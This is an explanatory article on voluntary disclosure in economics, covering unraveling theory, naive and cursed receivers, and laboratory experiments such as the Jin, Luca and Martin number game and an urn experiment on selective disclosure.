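# Do people see through non-disclosure? Evidence from experiments and markets

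## What a fully skeptical person would infer from silence

In economics, a disclosure problem arises when one party can choose whether to reveal a fact that another party wants to know. A restaurant owner knows the kitchen's hygiene grade, a food company knows how much fat its salad dressing contains, and a job applicant knows her test scores. Economists call the informed party the sender, the uninformed party the receiver, and the fact the state. The sender gains when the receiver thinks well of the state, while the receiver gains by judging it accurately. Disclosure is verifiable when the law, or the receiver's ability to check, rules out false statements, so that the sender can withhold the fact but cannot falsify it.

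Around 1980 several economists argued that receivers in this position should assume the worst about anything a sender withholds, and that senders would expect this and reveal nearly everything. If they were right, a mandatory disclosure law adds little where disclosure is cheap. But the argument depends on how people interpret silence, which is an empirical question.

### The unraveling argument

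In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran a laboratory game that illustrates a skeptical person's reasoning. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender either reports the true number or stays silent, and the receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more the higher the guess, and the receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the truth. A receiver who knows only the odds should guess 3, the prior mean (the average before any news).

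Suppose that every sender stays silent and receivers guess 3. Senders who hold a 4 or a 5 would do better to report, so they do. The silent senders now hold only 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, and receivers who realize this lower their guess to 2. The holder of a 3 then has a reason to report. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the holder of a 2 reports as well. Only holders of a 1 are still silent, and the correct guess after silence is 1. Economists call this process unraveling. It stops at 1 because receivers guess 1 whether or not the holder of a 1 reports.

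Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller states that there are at least six, there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty. Grossman stressed that they need no experience of the seller to reach this conclusion, because they can work out from his motives alone which kind of seller would profit from silence. The argument therefore applies to a monopolist with a new product, the case that most interested Grossman. The reasoning is also demanding for a buyer, who has no track record to learn from.

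Milgrom's proof in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) does not use the chain. No sender will accept a guess below his true number, because he can report the number and receive exactly that guess. So in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, no guess is too low. Receivers who reason correctly are also right on average, so if some guesses were too high, others would have to be too low. Every guess must therefore be exactly right. Milgrom described the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium as one of "extreme skepticism".

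Both versions rest on the same assumptions:

- Disclosure costs nothing, and the receiver can verify what the sender discloses.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the information. Milgrom pointed out how much this takes for granted: in his model the buyer can in effect check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- The receiver knows which fact is missing. Grossman conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law may help where product quality is so vague that a consumer has no idea what to ask.
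- The receiver knows that the sender wants a high guess.
- The receiver reasons correctly, and the sender expects this.

Grossman concluded that the government does not need to require disclosure when disclosure is free. He also warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly and asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution". Most of the later dispute about naivety concerns the last assumption on the list.

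### What happens when some receivers are naive

A naive receiver infers nothing from silence, so in the number game she guesses 3 whenever the sender says nothing. Suppose a share x of receivers are naive and the rest guess the true average of the silent senders' numbers. Senders care about the average guess across all receivers, as a shop does when it sells to both kinds of customer.

If only holders of a 1 stay silent, naive receivers guess 3 and the others guess 1, so the average guess is 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. The holder of a 2 gets a guess of 2 by reporting, so he reports as long as 1 + 2x is at most 2, which means x is at most 1/2.

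If holders of a 1 and a 2 both stay silent, the receivers who reason correctly guess 1.5. The average guess is then 3x + 1.5(1 − x), or 1.5 + 1.5x. The holder of a 2 is content to stay silent as long as the average guess is at least 2, which means x is at least 1/3.

The two ranges overlap. When x is below 1/3, only holders of a 1 hide their number. When x is above 1/2, holders of a 2 hide theirs too. Between 1/3 and 1/2, either outcome can persist. For example, if x = 0.4 and receivers expect a 2 to be reported, their average guess after silence is 1.8, so the holder of a 2 does better to report. If they expect a 2 to be hidden, their average guess is 2.1, so he does better to hide. Each expectation is self-fulfilling because hidden 2s raise the average number among silent senders, and skeptical receivers correctly raise their guess. Two markets with equally naive buyers can therefore settle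 at different levels of disclosure solely because of their histories.

Up to a third of receivers can be entirely naive while senders behave just as they would under full unraveling, so complete disclosure does not prove that the audience is skeptical. Holders of a 4 or a 5 never gain by hiding, even when every receiver is naive, because silence cannot earn them more than 3. The holder of a 3 hides only if x reaches 1, and is then indifferent between hiding and disclosing. High disclosure rates at the top of the scale therefore carry almost no information about how receivers think, and the informative behavior is that of senders just above the bottom.

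### Cursed and level-k beliefs

The share x is a bookkeeping device, and economists have proposed two accounts of the belief behind it. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, started from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay because they overlook what their rivals' low bids reveal. In their model each player correctly predicts how often others take each action but underestimates how far those actions depend on private information. A parameter χ (chi), between 0 and 1, measures the error. After silence, a cursed receiver assigns to each number t the probability

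[(1 − χ) × (chance that a holder of t stays silent ÷ overall chance of silence) + χ] × (prior probability of t).

With χ = 0 this is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on evidence, and with χ = 1 it is the prior, so the receiver learns nothing from silence. If holders of a 1 and a 2 hide, the overall chance of silence is 2/5 and a cursed receiver's average guess is 1.5 + 1.5χ, the same expression derived earlier with χ in place of x. The average guess is therefore 2.1 whether 40 percent of the crowd are fully naive or everyone is 40 percent cursed. But individual guesses split between 3 and 1.5 in the mixed crowd and cluster at 2.1 in the uniformly cursed one.

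Eyster and Rabin applied the idea to candidates for office who may conceal past indiscretions. Cursed voters may believe that even good candidates conceal, so a politician with a middling record can get away with saying nothing. Eyster and Rabin also refitted data from a laboratory auction and found that χ = 0.63 best described experienced bidders. In the number game, that value would be well within the range where 2s stay hidden, though bidders and people facing a silent seller may not err to the same degree.

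Cursed equilibrium does not fit disclosure games perfectly. Eyster and Rabin's definition gives every type of player the same available actions, but in a disclosure game only a sender who holds a 4 can report a 4. Applying the formula mechanically would make a cursed receiver doubt a verified 4, so the modeler has to assume separately that receivers believe verified reports and misinterpret only silence. Timing is another difficulty, because the receiver moves after seeing what the sender did. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the concept to games with several stages.

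Level-k reasoning explains the same guess differently. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, and each higher-level player assumes that others are one level below. A level-1 receiver believes that senders report or stay silent at random, so she guesses 3 after silence. A sender who expects that guess hides a 1 or a 2, and a receiver who anticipates this guesses 1.5. A sender who expects a guess of 1.5 reports a 2, and a receiver who anticipates that guesses 1. These are roughly the steps of the unraveling argument, and a level-k player stops partway through them.

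Jin and colleagues note that a fully cursed receiver and a level-1 receiver both believe that all five values of an undisclosed number remain equally likely. Guesses of 3 alone therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts. However, a cursed receiver knows how often senders stay silent overall, while a level-1 receiver need not, so an experimenter could in principle separate the two by asking receivers for that frequency.

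### Two benchmarks for a correct guess

Whether receivers guess too high depends on the standard. One standard is the equilibrium guess after silence, which is 1. Another is the best guess given how senders actually behaved, which is the average of the numbers they withheld. The two are equal only if disclosure unravels completely.

Suppose that all senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and that the two numbers are equally common. A receiver who guesses 1.5 is right on average, but the equilibrium standard counts her guess as half a point too high, because the equilibrium guess is 1. A receiver who guesses 1 meets that standard but underestimates the silent senders on average. The standard based on senders' actual behavior is fairer for judging whether people see through silence, because a receiver should not count as naive for declining to assume that senders disclose more than they do. The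 equilibrium standard is still useful for measuring how far the whole market falls short of full disclosure.

The response gap is the receiver's guess minus the best guess given actual behavior, so a positive gap means over-optimism. To compare studies with different scales, it helps to express the receiver's adjustment as a share of the adjustment that the facts called for:

share of the warranted discount = (prior mean − guess after silence) ÷ (prior mean − true mean of what senders withheld).

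A fully naive audience scores 0, and an audience that is correct on average scores 1. With an average guess of 2.1 and a true mean of 1.5, the share is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 0.6. In the model above, the share always equals 1 − x, regardless of which senders hide. The response gap changes with which senders hide. With x = 0.4, it is 0.8 when only 1s are hidden and 0.6 when 2s are hidden as well.

The measure has weaknesses. When senders withhold almost everything, the true mean is close to the prior mean, so the denominator is small and small errors in the guess change the share a lot. The share can also exceed 1 if receivers guess below the true mean. Because it describes an average, it can hide individual errors. If senders holding 1, 2 and 3 all stay silent, the true mean is 2, and if half the receivers guess 1 and half guess 3, the share is 1 even though every receiver is wrong by a full point.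 A low share also doesn't show why receivers guessed too high, since confusion about the rules or a wish to be kind to the sender would also lower it.

### Reasons for silence that need no naivety

A sender may stay silent even before a perfectly skeptical audience if one of the other assumptions fails. The simplest case is when disclosure has a cost, which may be the expense of verification or the harm that follows when competitors or regulators learn the fact. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, trace this line of work to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose that reporting in the number game costs the sender the equivalent of 0.75 points. If senders holding a 1 or a 2 stay silent, receivers correctly guess 1.5. The holder of a 2 would net only 1.25 by reporting, so he stays silent, while the holder of a 3 nets 2.25 and reports.

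A cost does not always have this effect. In this game, a cost below half a point leaves only holders of a 1 silent. Bertomeu and colleagues show more generally that full disclosure can survive positive costs, for instance when extremely bad outcomes are common enough that silence would look very bad. They say the usual claim that costs imply withholding is incorrect.

Dye (1985) relaxed a different assumption, that receivers know the sender is informed. A sender with no information cannot prove that he has none, so an informed sender with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for an uninformed one. Imagine 100 senders, of whom 20 never see their number. Of the 80 who do, 16 hold a 1 and 16 hold a 2. If those 32 stay silent along with the 20 uninformed senders, the average number among the silent is 108 ÷ 52, or about 2.08. The holder of a 2 therefore gains a little by staying silent, while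 the holder of a 3 still reports. Even if every receiver reasons flawlessly, one uninformed sender in six is enough for holders of a 2 to stay silent.

Verification may also be too coarse. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, cites several models in which unraveling breaks down because some senders have no message that sets them apart. If the only available certificate reads "3 or more", someone with a 2 cannot distinguish himself from someone with a 1, so he has to stay silent. In Escudé's own model, the sender decides privately what to learn. Under fairly mild conditions he then reveals everything he has learned, but he may deliberately avoid learning too much, as when a company never tests its product and so has no results to withhold.

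Jin and colleagues also list fear of setting a precedent as a motive for silence, since a firm that announces good results this year will find it harder to explain its silence next year. They also mention countersignaling, which Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) analyzed. In countersignaling, receivers have another, imperfect source of information about senders, such as reputation. Middling senders disclose to avoid being confused with the worst. The best senders trust their reputation to prevent that confusion, so they stay silent to set themselves apart from the middling ones. A celebrated restaurant might leave a top hygiene grade off its door for this reason. Because both the best and the worst senders stay silent, a receiver who always assumed the worst would misjudge the best.

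The number game shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell these explanations apart. In each row below, players with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and every other player who knows his number reports it.

| Why holders of a 1 and a 2 stay silent | Average guess after silence | True average among silent senders | Share of the warranted discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of receivers are naive | 2.10 | 1.50 | 0.6 |
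| Reporting costs 0.75 points | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| One sender in five never sees the number | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1 |

An observer who watches only the senders who know their numbers cannot tell the rows apart. Silence in a market therefore does not prove that buyers are naive. Neither does a mild reaction to silence, because the guesses in the top and bottom rows are almost identical and only the one in the top row is a mistake. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know the true state behind the silence. An experimenter knows it because the computer drew the number, but in a market someone has to measure what the sellers left out.

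## Laboratory experiments in which the sender discloses a fact or stays silent

Jin and colleagues ran their number game under conditions that favor unraveling. Disclosure was free, every sender knew her number, and both players learned this from the instructions. Disclosure costs, uninformed senders and coarse certificates therefore could not explain any silence they observed.

### How the number game worked

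The main sessions took place at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds. The software paired players anonymously and at random in every round, so they had little chance to build reputations. It called the sender the "S Player" and the receiver the "R Player" to keep players from thinking of a shop and a customer. When a sender chose not to report, the message area on the receiver's screen stayed blank, and the instructions had explained what a blank meant. The receiver could then guess any whole or half number from 1 to 5.

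A receiver whose guess missed by a distance d earned 110 − 20 × d^1.4 units of laboratory money. The sender earned 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4, whatever the true number was. A table on the screen showed players every payoff. An exact guess earned the receiver 110 units, a miss of one point 90, and a miss of two points 57. The sender lost 29 units if the receiver guessed 1, but gained 17 from a guess of 2 and 57 from a guess of 3. A silent sender with a 1 therefore earned about 86 units more if the receiver drew no inference from silence and guessed 3 than if the receiver assumed the worst and guessed 1. Players took home $26.60 on average, including $5 for showing up.

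Jin and colleagues varied two things, whether players learned the outcome of each round and whether they kept the same role:

- 114 people kept one role throughout and learned nothing after each round.
- 120 people switched roles at random and also learned nothing.
- 90 people switched roles at random and saw, after every round, the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

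No group had both feedback and fixed roles, so the experiment cannot show whether feedback would work as well on people who only play the receiver.

The figures below come from the 2018 revision of the working paper. The online appendix to the 2021 article by Jin and colleagues gives the same reporting rates and guesses for the group that switched roles without feedback, but does not repeat the figures for the other two groups. Jin and colleagues described receivers in general as insufficiently skeptical in the 2018 abstract, but changed this to "many" receivers in 2021, which fits the individual data better.

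### How much senders hid and how far receivers discounted silence

The last row of this table is arithmetic from the two rows above it, with a prior mean of 3.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a 1 who reported | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Holders of a 2 who reported | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Holders of a 3 who reported | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
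| Holders of a 4 who reported | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Holders of a 5 who reported | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.734 | 1.802 | 1.680 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.243 | 2.283 | 1.897 |
| Share of the warranted discount | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Without feedback, receivers lowered their guess by about three quarters of a point when the sender stayed silent, while the correct reduction was about one and a quarter points. They understood that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad. Their reduction was 0.60 of the correct one, which is what a group with 40 percent naive receivers would produce. With that many naive receivers, senders with a 2 can settle on either hiding or reporting it, and in the experiment 42 percent of them reported it.

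Hiding a 2 was a reasonable choice. If 40 percent of receivers guess 3 after silence and the others guess 1.5, then with the payoffs above, a sender with a 2 expects about 20 units from staying silent, compared with 17 from a report that the receiver believes. Roughly one in nine senders with a 1 reported it, and they gave up much more by doing so than senders who reported a 2.

The 60 percent figure slightly overstates how well receivers did. About half of the withheld numbers were 1s, most of the rest were 2s, and a few were higher. With that distribution, the most profitable guess under this payoff rule is a little below the average. Jin and colleagues calculate it as 1.62 for the fixed-role group. Measured against that guess, receivers made about 55 percent of the warranted discount.

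When senders stayed silent, receivers in the fixed-role group earned 10.5 percent less than they would have with the best available guess, and 22 percent less than they would have under full unraveling. More than half of the 22 percent loss would have remained even with the best guesses, because receivers can't be sure of the number when senders hide 2s and 3s.

Jin and colleagues also considered whether the players had settled on a different equilibrium. Everyone can stay silent in equilibrium if receivers would answer any report, even a verified 5, with a guess of 1. No sender then gains by reporting, and because nobody reports, guessing this way never lowers a receiver's payoff. But Jin and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where two or more numbers are hidden, at least one number above 1 is never reported. Senders in their experiment reported every number at least some of the time,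 so their behavior did not fit such an equilibrium.

Receivers also guessed too high in other sessions. Jin and colleagues ran the version with changing roles and no feedback on 212 people at New York University. After silence, receivers there guessed 2.076 on average when the true average was 1.628, so they made 67 percent of the warranted discount. Jin and colleagues also ran it at Harvard with 84 people and secret numbers from 1 to 10. Receivers guessed 3.42 on average when the withheld numbers averaged 2.62. Only 41 percent of holders of a 3 reported it, about the same rate as for a 2 on the shorter scale. Jin and colleagues conclude that their findings hold on the longer scale, and receivers did still guess too high. Their guesses were off by more points than on the short scale, but because the prior mean was now 5.5, they made 72 percent of the warranted discount, which is somewhat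 more than on the short scale.

### Stakes, experience as a sender, and statistics

To test whether receivers had guessed carelessly because little money was at stake, the experimenters had the fixed-role group make one more decision after the 45 rounds, at ten times the usual pay. Each participant played against a computer that replayed a choice from an earlier round, so receivers faced a randomly chosen past silence. The 57 receivers fell 9.3 percent short of the best achievable payoff, compared with 10.5 percent before, a difference that was not statistically significant. Senders improved from 5.5 percent short to 3.4 percent. The higher stakes were still small. At the receivers' exchange rate of 250 units to the dollar, a perfect guess earned $4.40 instead of 44 cents, and guessing 2 when the number was 1 cost 80 cents instead of 8. The result makes simple inattention a less likely explanation,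 but it does not show how people guess when much more money is at stake.

Without feedback, average over-guessing was about the same whether or not players changed roles, even though someone who has just hidden a 2 knows why a person would do that. In the groups with changing roles, a player had a 94 percent chance of having played both roles by the fifth round. The round-by-round figures rule out an effect of changing roles less clearly. The table gives the share of the warranted discount in each third of the experiment, again calculated from the published averages.

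| Rounds | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 16–30 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 31–45 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Players who switched roles improved, though from a lower start, while those who kept one role ended where they had begun. The evidence that switching caused the improvement is weak. In one of two regressions, guesses fell faster with switching at the 10 percent significance level, and in the other the difference was not significant.

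Statistics about senders did not help either. After round 45, both groups with changing roles saw a table of how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Averaging the withheld numbers in that table gives the correct guess. Over the next five rounds, the average guess after silence in the group without feedback went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the true average was about 1.6. In the feedback group it rose from 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was statistically significant. Receivers had to calculate the average themselves, so they may have had trouble using the table rather than refused to believe it. The experiment did not test whether they would guess better if simply told that the average number withheld so far was 1.6.

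### What receivers learned from feedback

Feedback after every round nearly eliminated the error. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got it guessed 1.495 after silence, when the true average was 1.464, so they discounted silence 98 percent as much as was warranted. Learning that a guess had been too high led receivers to guess lower the next time. In Jin and colleagues' regressions, guesses fell by about 0.58 points after an over-guess in the feedback group and by 0.19 points in the fixed-role group without feedback. Some drop would occur anyway, because a more ordinary guess tends to follow a very high one. Among receivers whose previous guess was between 2 and 3, the drop was about 0.46 points with feedback and 0.07 without it.

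These receivers do not seem to have learned how senders behave. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked everyone who had played the receiver how often senders had reported each number. The feedback group believed that 32 percent of senders holding a 2 had reported it, when 50 percent had. The gap was no smaller than in the other groups, and it is larger when the answers are compared with the last 15 rounds alone. The receivers probably adjusted their guesses by trial and error. People who learn that way may have nothing to carry over to a new kind of product, where they would have to reason afresh about the seller's motives.

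Senders' beliefs were far more accurate. In the fixed-role group, senders thought that receivers guessed 2.27 after silence, and the true figure was 2.24. With changing roles and no feedback, the belief was 2.14 and the true figure 2.28. In the feedback group, the belief was 1.62, below the true average of 1.90 for the whole experiment but close to the level of the final rounds. More than 85 percent of senders' decisions were consistent with their stated beliefs, meaning that they reported numbers above the belief and hid numbers below it. Senders therefore judged receivers well while receivers misjudged silence, even though both were drawn from the same pool and, in two groups, were the same people.

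Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder than the sender's. A sender knows her number and only has to predict what the receiver will guess if she stays silent. The receiver can't see the number, so she has to imagine what a sender would do with each of the five possible numbers and then weigh those possibilities. They cite voting experiments in which people struggled with this kind of hypothetical thinking.

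Receivers' mistaken beliefs about how often senders reported 2s cannot alone explain much of the over-guessing. In the fixed-role group, receivers thought that 27 percent of senders with a 2 reported it, when 42 percent did. If 27 percent had been the true rate and the other four rates had stayed the same, the correct guess after silence would have been only about 0.02 points higher, because 2 is already close to the average of the withheld numbers. Receivers also underestimated how often senders reported 3s, which matters more. But even a receiver who made the error about 2s and also believed that only half of senders with a 3 reported it should have guessed about 1.9 rather than 2.24.

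The averages probably combine two sorts of receiver. Jin and colleagues estimated each person's naivety from her guesses, and most estimates lay near one end of the scale or the other, meaning that most receivers drew either nearly the right inference or almost none. This resembles the mixed crowd of the simple model more than a population in which everyone is 40 percent cursed. Receivers' stated beliefs support these estimates only loosely. Jin and colleagues call the correlation between the two high, but it is 0.32 overall and 0.52 in the fixed-role group. They did not pay for accurate answers, and they asked about beliefs only after all 45 rounds, when beliefs in the feedback group had had time to change.

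### Naivety, confusion and kindness

Guesses after silence could also be too high for reasons unrelated to inference. Some receivers guessed wrongly even when they could see the number. In the fixed-role group, the average guess was 1.25 after a reported 1 and 4.71 after a reported 5. A confused player who guesses at random will average 3, and a kind one may overstate a low number to spare the sender a loss. Either behavior would look like naivety when the sender stays silent.

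Jin and colleagues used the guesses about reported numbers to measure random guessing and kindness. They excluded receivers who got more than three quarters of reported numbers wrong. Among the rest, they estimated that 11.4 percent of decisions were random in the fixed-role group, 7.8 percent in the group with changing roles, and 4.6 percent in the group with changing roles and feedback. They estimated that kindness affected 3.4 to 4 percent of decisions. They then applied these rates to the rounds in which the sender stayed silent and estimated how much naivety they had to add to match the guesses. They modeled a receiver's belief about the withheld number as a mix of the true frequencies and the naive view that all five numbers remain equally likely.

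The estimated weight on the naive view is between 4 and 58.6 percent in the fixed-role group, between 2.9 and 56.2 percent with changing roles and no feedback, and between 0.1 and 14 percent with feedback. The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in half points, so someone who believes the average withheld number is a little under 2 and someone who believes it is a little over 2 will both guess 2. The simple model's figure of 40 percent lies inside the first two ranges, but the estimation cannot distinguish it from other values in those ranges.

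Jin and colleagues report that adding naivety to their model cuts the gap between the predicted and actual average guess from 1.2–1.4 points to less than a quarter of a point. This comparison exaggerates the role of naivety. In the 2018 version, the model without naivety predicts the same guesses for withheld numbers as for reported ones, about 4.8 for a hidden 5, even though no receiver can tell a hidden 5 from a hidden 1. A fairer comparison would assume that receivers know how often each number is withheld, but not which number they are facing. Receivers in the fixed-role group should then guess 1.5, or about 1.7 on average once the estimated confusion and kindness are included. The actual average was 2.24. That leaves roughly half a point unexplained, which is a large error on a five-point scale but less than half the one Jin and colleagues report.

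This exercise also assumes that people are as confused after silence as they are after a report. Copying a number from the screen is easier than working out what a blank implies, so some of what the model classifies as naivety may be confusion. The difference hardly matters to a seller deciding whether to keep quiet, but it affects the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions help people who are confused and may do nothing for those who understand the rules but draw no inference from silence.

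Two smaller tests at New York University suggest that neither kindness towards senders nor risk aversion explains the high guesses. In the first, 26 people guessed a withheld number from an earlier round against a computer, so no human sender's pay depended on the guess. If kindness had inflated the earlier guesses, the new ones should have been lower, but they were 0.21 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jin and colleagues read the rise as a possible sign that receivers had been punishing silent senders. In the second, a separate group of 38 chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and the more cautious members did not guess significantly higher after silence. Both samples are too small to rule out modest effects. Risk aversion could explain little anyway, because a clearly cautious receiver in the fixed-role group should guess 1.67 rather than 1.62.

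### Earlier asset markets came closer to full disclosure

Economists had tested unraveling in the laboratory long before, mostly in small markets for assets, and the theory did better in those experiments. In Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, sellers knew more about an item's quality than any potential buyer and could either reveal it or make buyers bid blind. A model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behavior well. The markets did not start out in that state but moved toward it through a visible process of unraveling, and by the end the items tended to go to the buyers who valued them most.

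In 1991 King and Wallin found similar support for unraveling when the seller of an asset could disclose its dividend to investors. Their *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller's Level of Information Is Unknown* (1991), as described by Jin and colleagues, allowed for sellers who knew nothing. As in Dye's model, paying a moderate price for an asset whose dividend was undisclosed would then not necessarily be a mistake.

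*Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets* (Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, 1999) compared three rules for sellers who knew an asset's quality. Under the first, sellers could not communicate. Under the second, they could announce any range of qualities, true or false. Under the third, an antifraud rule, the range had to include the true quality, so sellers could be vague but could not lie. The market was more efficient under the second rule than under the first, but sellers often exaggerated and buyers who relied on them often overpaid. The antifraud rule made the market more efficient still and ended the transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers. According to Jin and colleagues, sellers' reports under this rule converged to the unraveling prediction.

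Competition among buyers should have made silence more rewarding for sellers in these markets than in the number game. An auctioned item goes to the highest bidder, so its price depends on the most optimistic buyer, whereas in a game with one receiver the naive and the skeptical count equally. If 40 percent of buyers are naive and four buyers bid, the chance that at least one bidder is naive is 87 percent. Auction prices are also harder to interpret. When the winner pays her own bid, sensible buyers leave room for a profit by bidding less than they think the item is worth, so a low price for an undisclosed item need not mean that they saw through the silence. Jin and colleagues asked for a simple guess instead of a bid partly to avoid such influences.

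Feedback is a more plausible explanation. A buyer who overpays for a laboratory asset loses money when its true quality determines her payoff, and she can notice this in a market that runs for many periods. The gradual unraveling in the 1989 markets resembles the progress of the feedback group in the number game, which made 73 percent of the warranted discount in its first 15 rounds and 98 percent in its last. On this view the two sets of results are compatible, since the older results describe markets after buyers have lost money on their mistakes, and the results without feedback describe how people judge silence before that happens. But none of these experiments adds bidders to the number game, or removes feedback from an asset market, while keeping everything else the same. The explanation therefore rests on comparing studies that also differ in their instructions, payoffs and subjects.

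Some failures to disclose come from senders rather than receivers. In *Privacy Concerns, Voluntary Disclosure of Information, and Unraveling* (2015), Benndorf, Kübler and Normann ran a labor-market experiment in which several senders competed through disclosure. As Jin and colleagues point out, a computer played the receiver by a fixed rule, so no receiver could be naive. Unraveling was still incomplete, which must have been due to the senders. They may not have thought through what the others would do, or may have preferred to keep the information private even at some cost.

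The same problem appears to a small degree in the number game. In the last five rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 1.43 on average after silence, so senders with a 2 did clearly better by reporting it, but only two thirds did. This is based on just 36 decisions, but it suggests that senders were slow to adjust once receivers had become skeptical. Earlier in the game, and throughout the groups without feedback, senders' silence was mostly a sensible response to receivers who guessed too high. Limited reasoning by senders can thus slow unraveling, but it does not explain why receivers lowered their guesses after silence by only 60 percent of the amount that the silent senders' actual numbers warranted.

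### What students guessing numbers can show about markets

The game was deliberately artificial and met nearly every condition in the theory except correct reasoning, which was up to the players. Students at two selective universities still discounted silence by only about two thirds of the proper amount, and neither hidden costs nor doubts about whether the sender knew the fact could explain the shortfall. People who understand the rules reasonably well can therefore still be insufficiently skeptical of silence, and senders notice this and profit from it.

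The laboratory results do not give a percentage that can be applied to shoppers. The laboratory probably made skepticism easier in some respects. The receiver knew which fact was missing and the range of values it could take, saw a blank space where it would have been, and had to make a guess. A shopper may pick up a bottle of salad dressing without noticing that the label omits the fat content, and so never wonder why. But shoppers also have advantages that the receivers lacked. They have dealt with advertisers before and may distrust them in a way that nobody distrusts an "S Player", and they can ask a friend or buy a brand they know.

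Jin and colleagues distinguish between markets by the feedback buyers get. People who buy a cereal find out whether it is crunchy when they eat it, and after enough purchases the makers of crunchy cereal may have every reason to advertise the fact. Eating does not reveal the fat in a salad dressing or the state of a restaurant kitchen. Receivers in the experiment judged silence correctly only after dozens of rounds, each followed immediately by the exact number the sender had withheld, and few buyers of salad dressing will ever get such feedback even once.

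## Laboratory experiments in which the sender picks among many true facts

In the number game the sender had one fact, so she could mislead only by saying nothing. Advertisers, job applicants and researchers usually have many facts and room for only a few. Even if they use all the room and state nothing false, they can mislead by choosing the most favorable facts. This is selection, whereas concealment means disclosing less than one could. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) cites Allcott's 2015 study of the Opower energy conservation program as an example of selection. The sponsoring company chose the first ten trial sites, and the results there significantly overstated the program's effect at the next 101.

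Selection is harder to notice than concealment because it leaves no visible gap. When a sender in the number game stays silent, the receiver can assume the worst. But a receiver who sees one good fact chosen from fifty should conclude that she has learned almost nothing about the product's quality, because good and bad products alike will have at least one good fact in fifty.

### The urn experiment

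Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, built an experiment in which both distortions can occur. The computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and shows the sender its color. Each urn holds balls marked with four letters, in these proportions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

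The computer then draws N balls from the urn with replacement and shows them all to the sender. He passes up to K of them to the receiver, who states her estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns 100 points times her estimate, whatever the urn's color. The receiver wins either 100 points or nothing, and the payment rule makes her chance of winning highest if she states her true belief.

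Farina and colleagues ran six versions, with K equal to 1 or 3 and N equal to K, 10 or 50. When N equals K, the sender can hide balls but has no extra ones to show in their place. When N is larger, he can fill every slot and still leave out the bad balls. The 414 participants, students at Columbia and New York University, each took part in one version and played 30 rounds in a fixed role, with a new random partner each round. After each round, both players saw the color of the urn, all the balls the sender had held, the ones he had shown, the guess and the payoffs. Jin and colleagues had not tested fixed roles together with feedback. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when players had some experience.

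### How much an A should count

Suppose K is 1 and the sender always shows his best ball. If he has only one ball, he shows an A 45 percent of the time when the urn is red and 10 percent of the time when it is yellow. The probability of red after an A is therefore 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82.

With ten balls, the sender can show an A if at least one is an A. The chance of that is 1 − 0.55^10, or 0.997, with a red urn, and 1 − 0.90^10, or 0.651, with a yellow one. The probability of red falls to 0.997 ÷ (0.997 + 0.651), or 0.60. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields at least one A 99.5 percent of the time, so the probability of red is 0.50, the same as before the receiver saw anything.

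The same method gives the correct guess after other messages:

| What the receiver sees | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A (K = 1) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One B (K = 1) | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Three As (K = 3) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

A naive receiver uses the first column whatever N is. When the sender chooses from ten balls and shows an A, the receiver is 22 points too optimistic on a 100-point scale. Her error is larger after a B, even though a B is only mediocre evidence. She is then 55 points too optimistic, because a sender with ten balls from a red urn almost always has an A to show.

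Farina and colleagues call the first effect imitation, because a larger pool lets holders of yellow urns send the same messages as holders of red ones. They call the second revelation, because a poor message reveals more about the urn when the pool is larger. Which effect is stronger depends on K. If senders show their best three balls, a receiver who reasons correctly learns more when N is 10 than when it is 3, but very little when it is 50.

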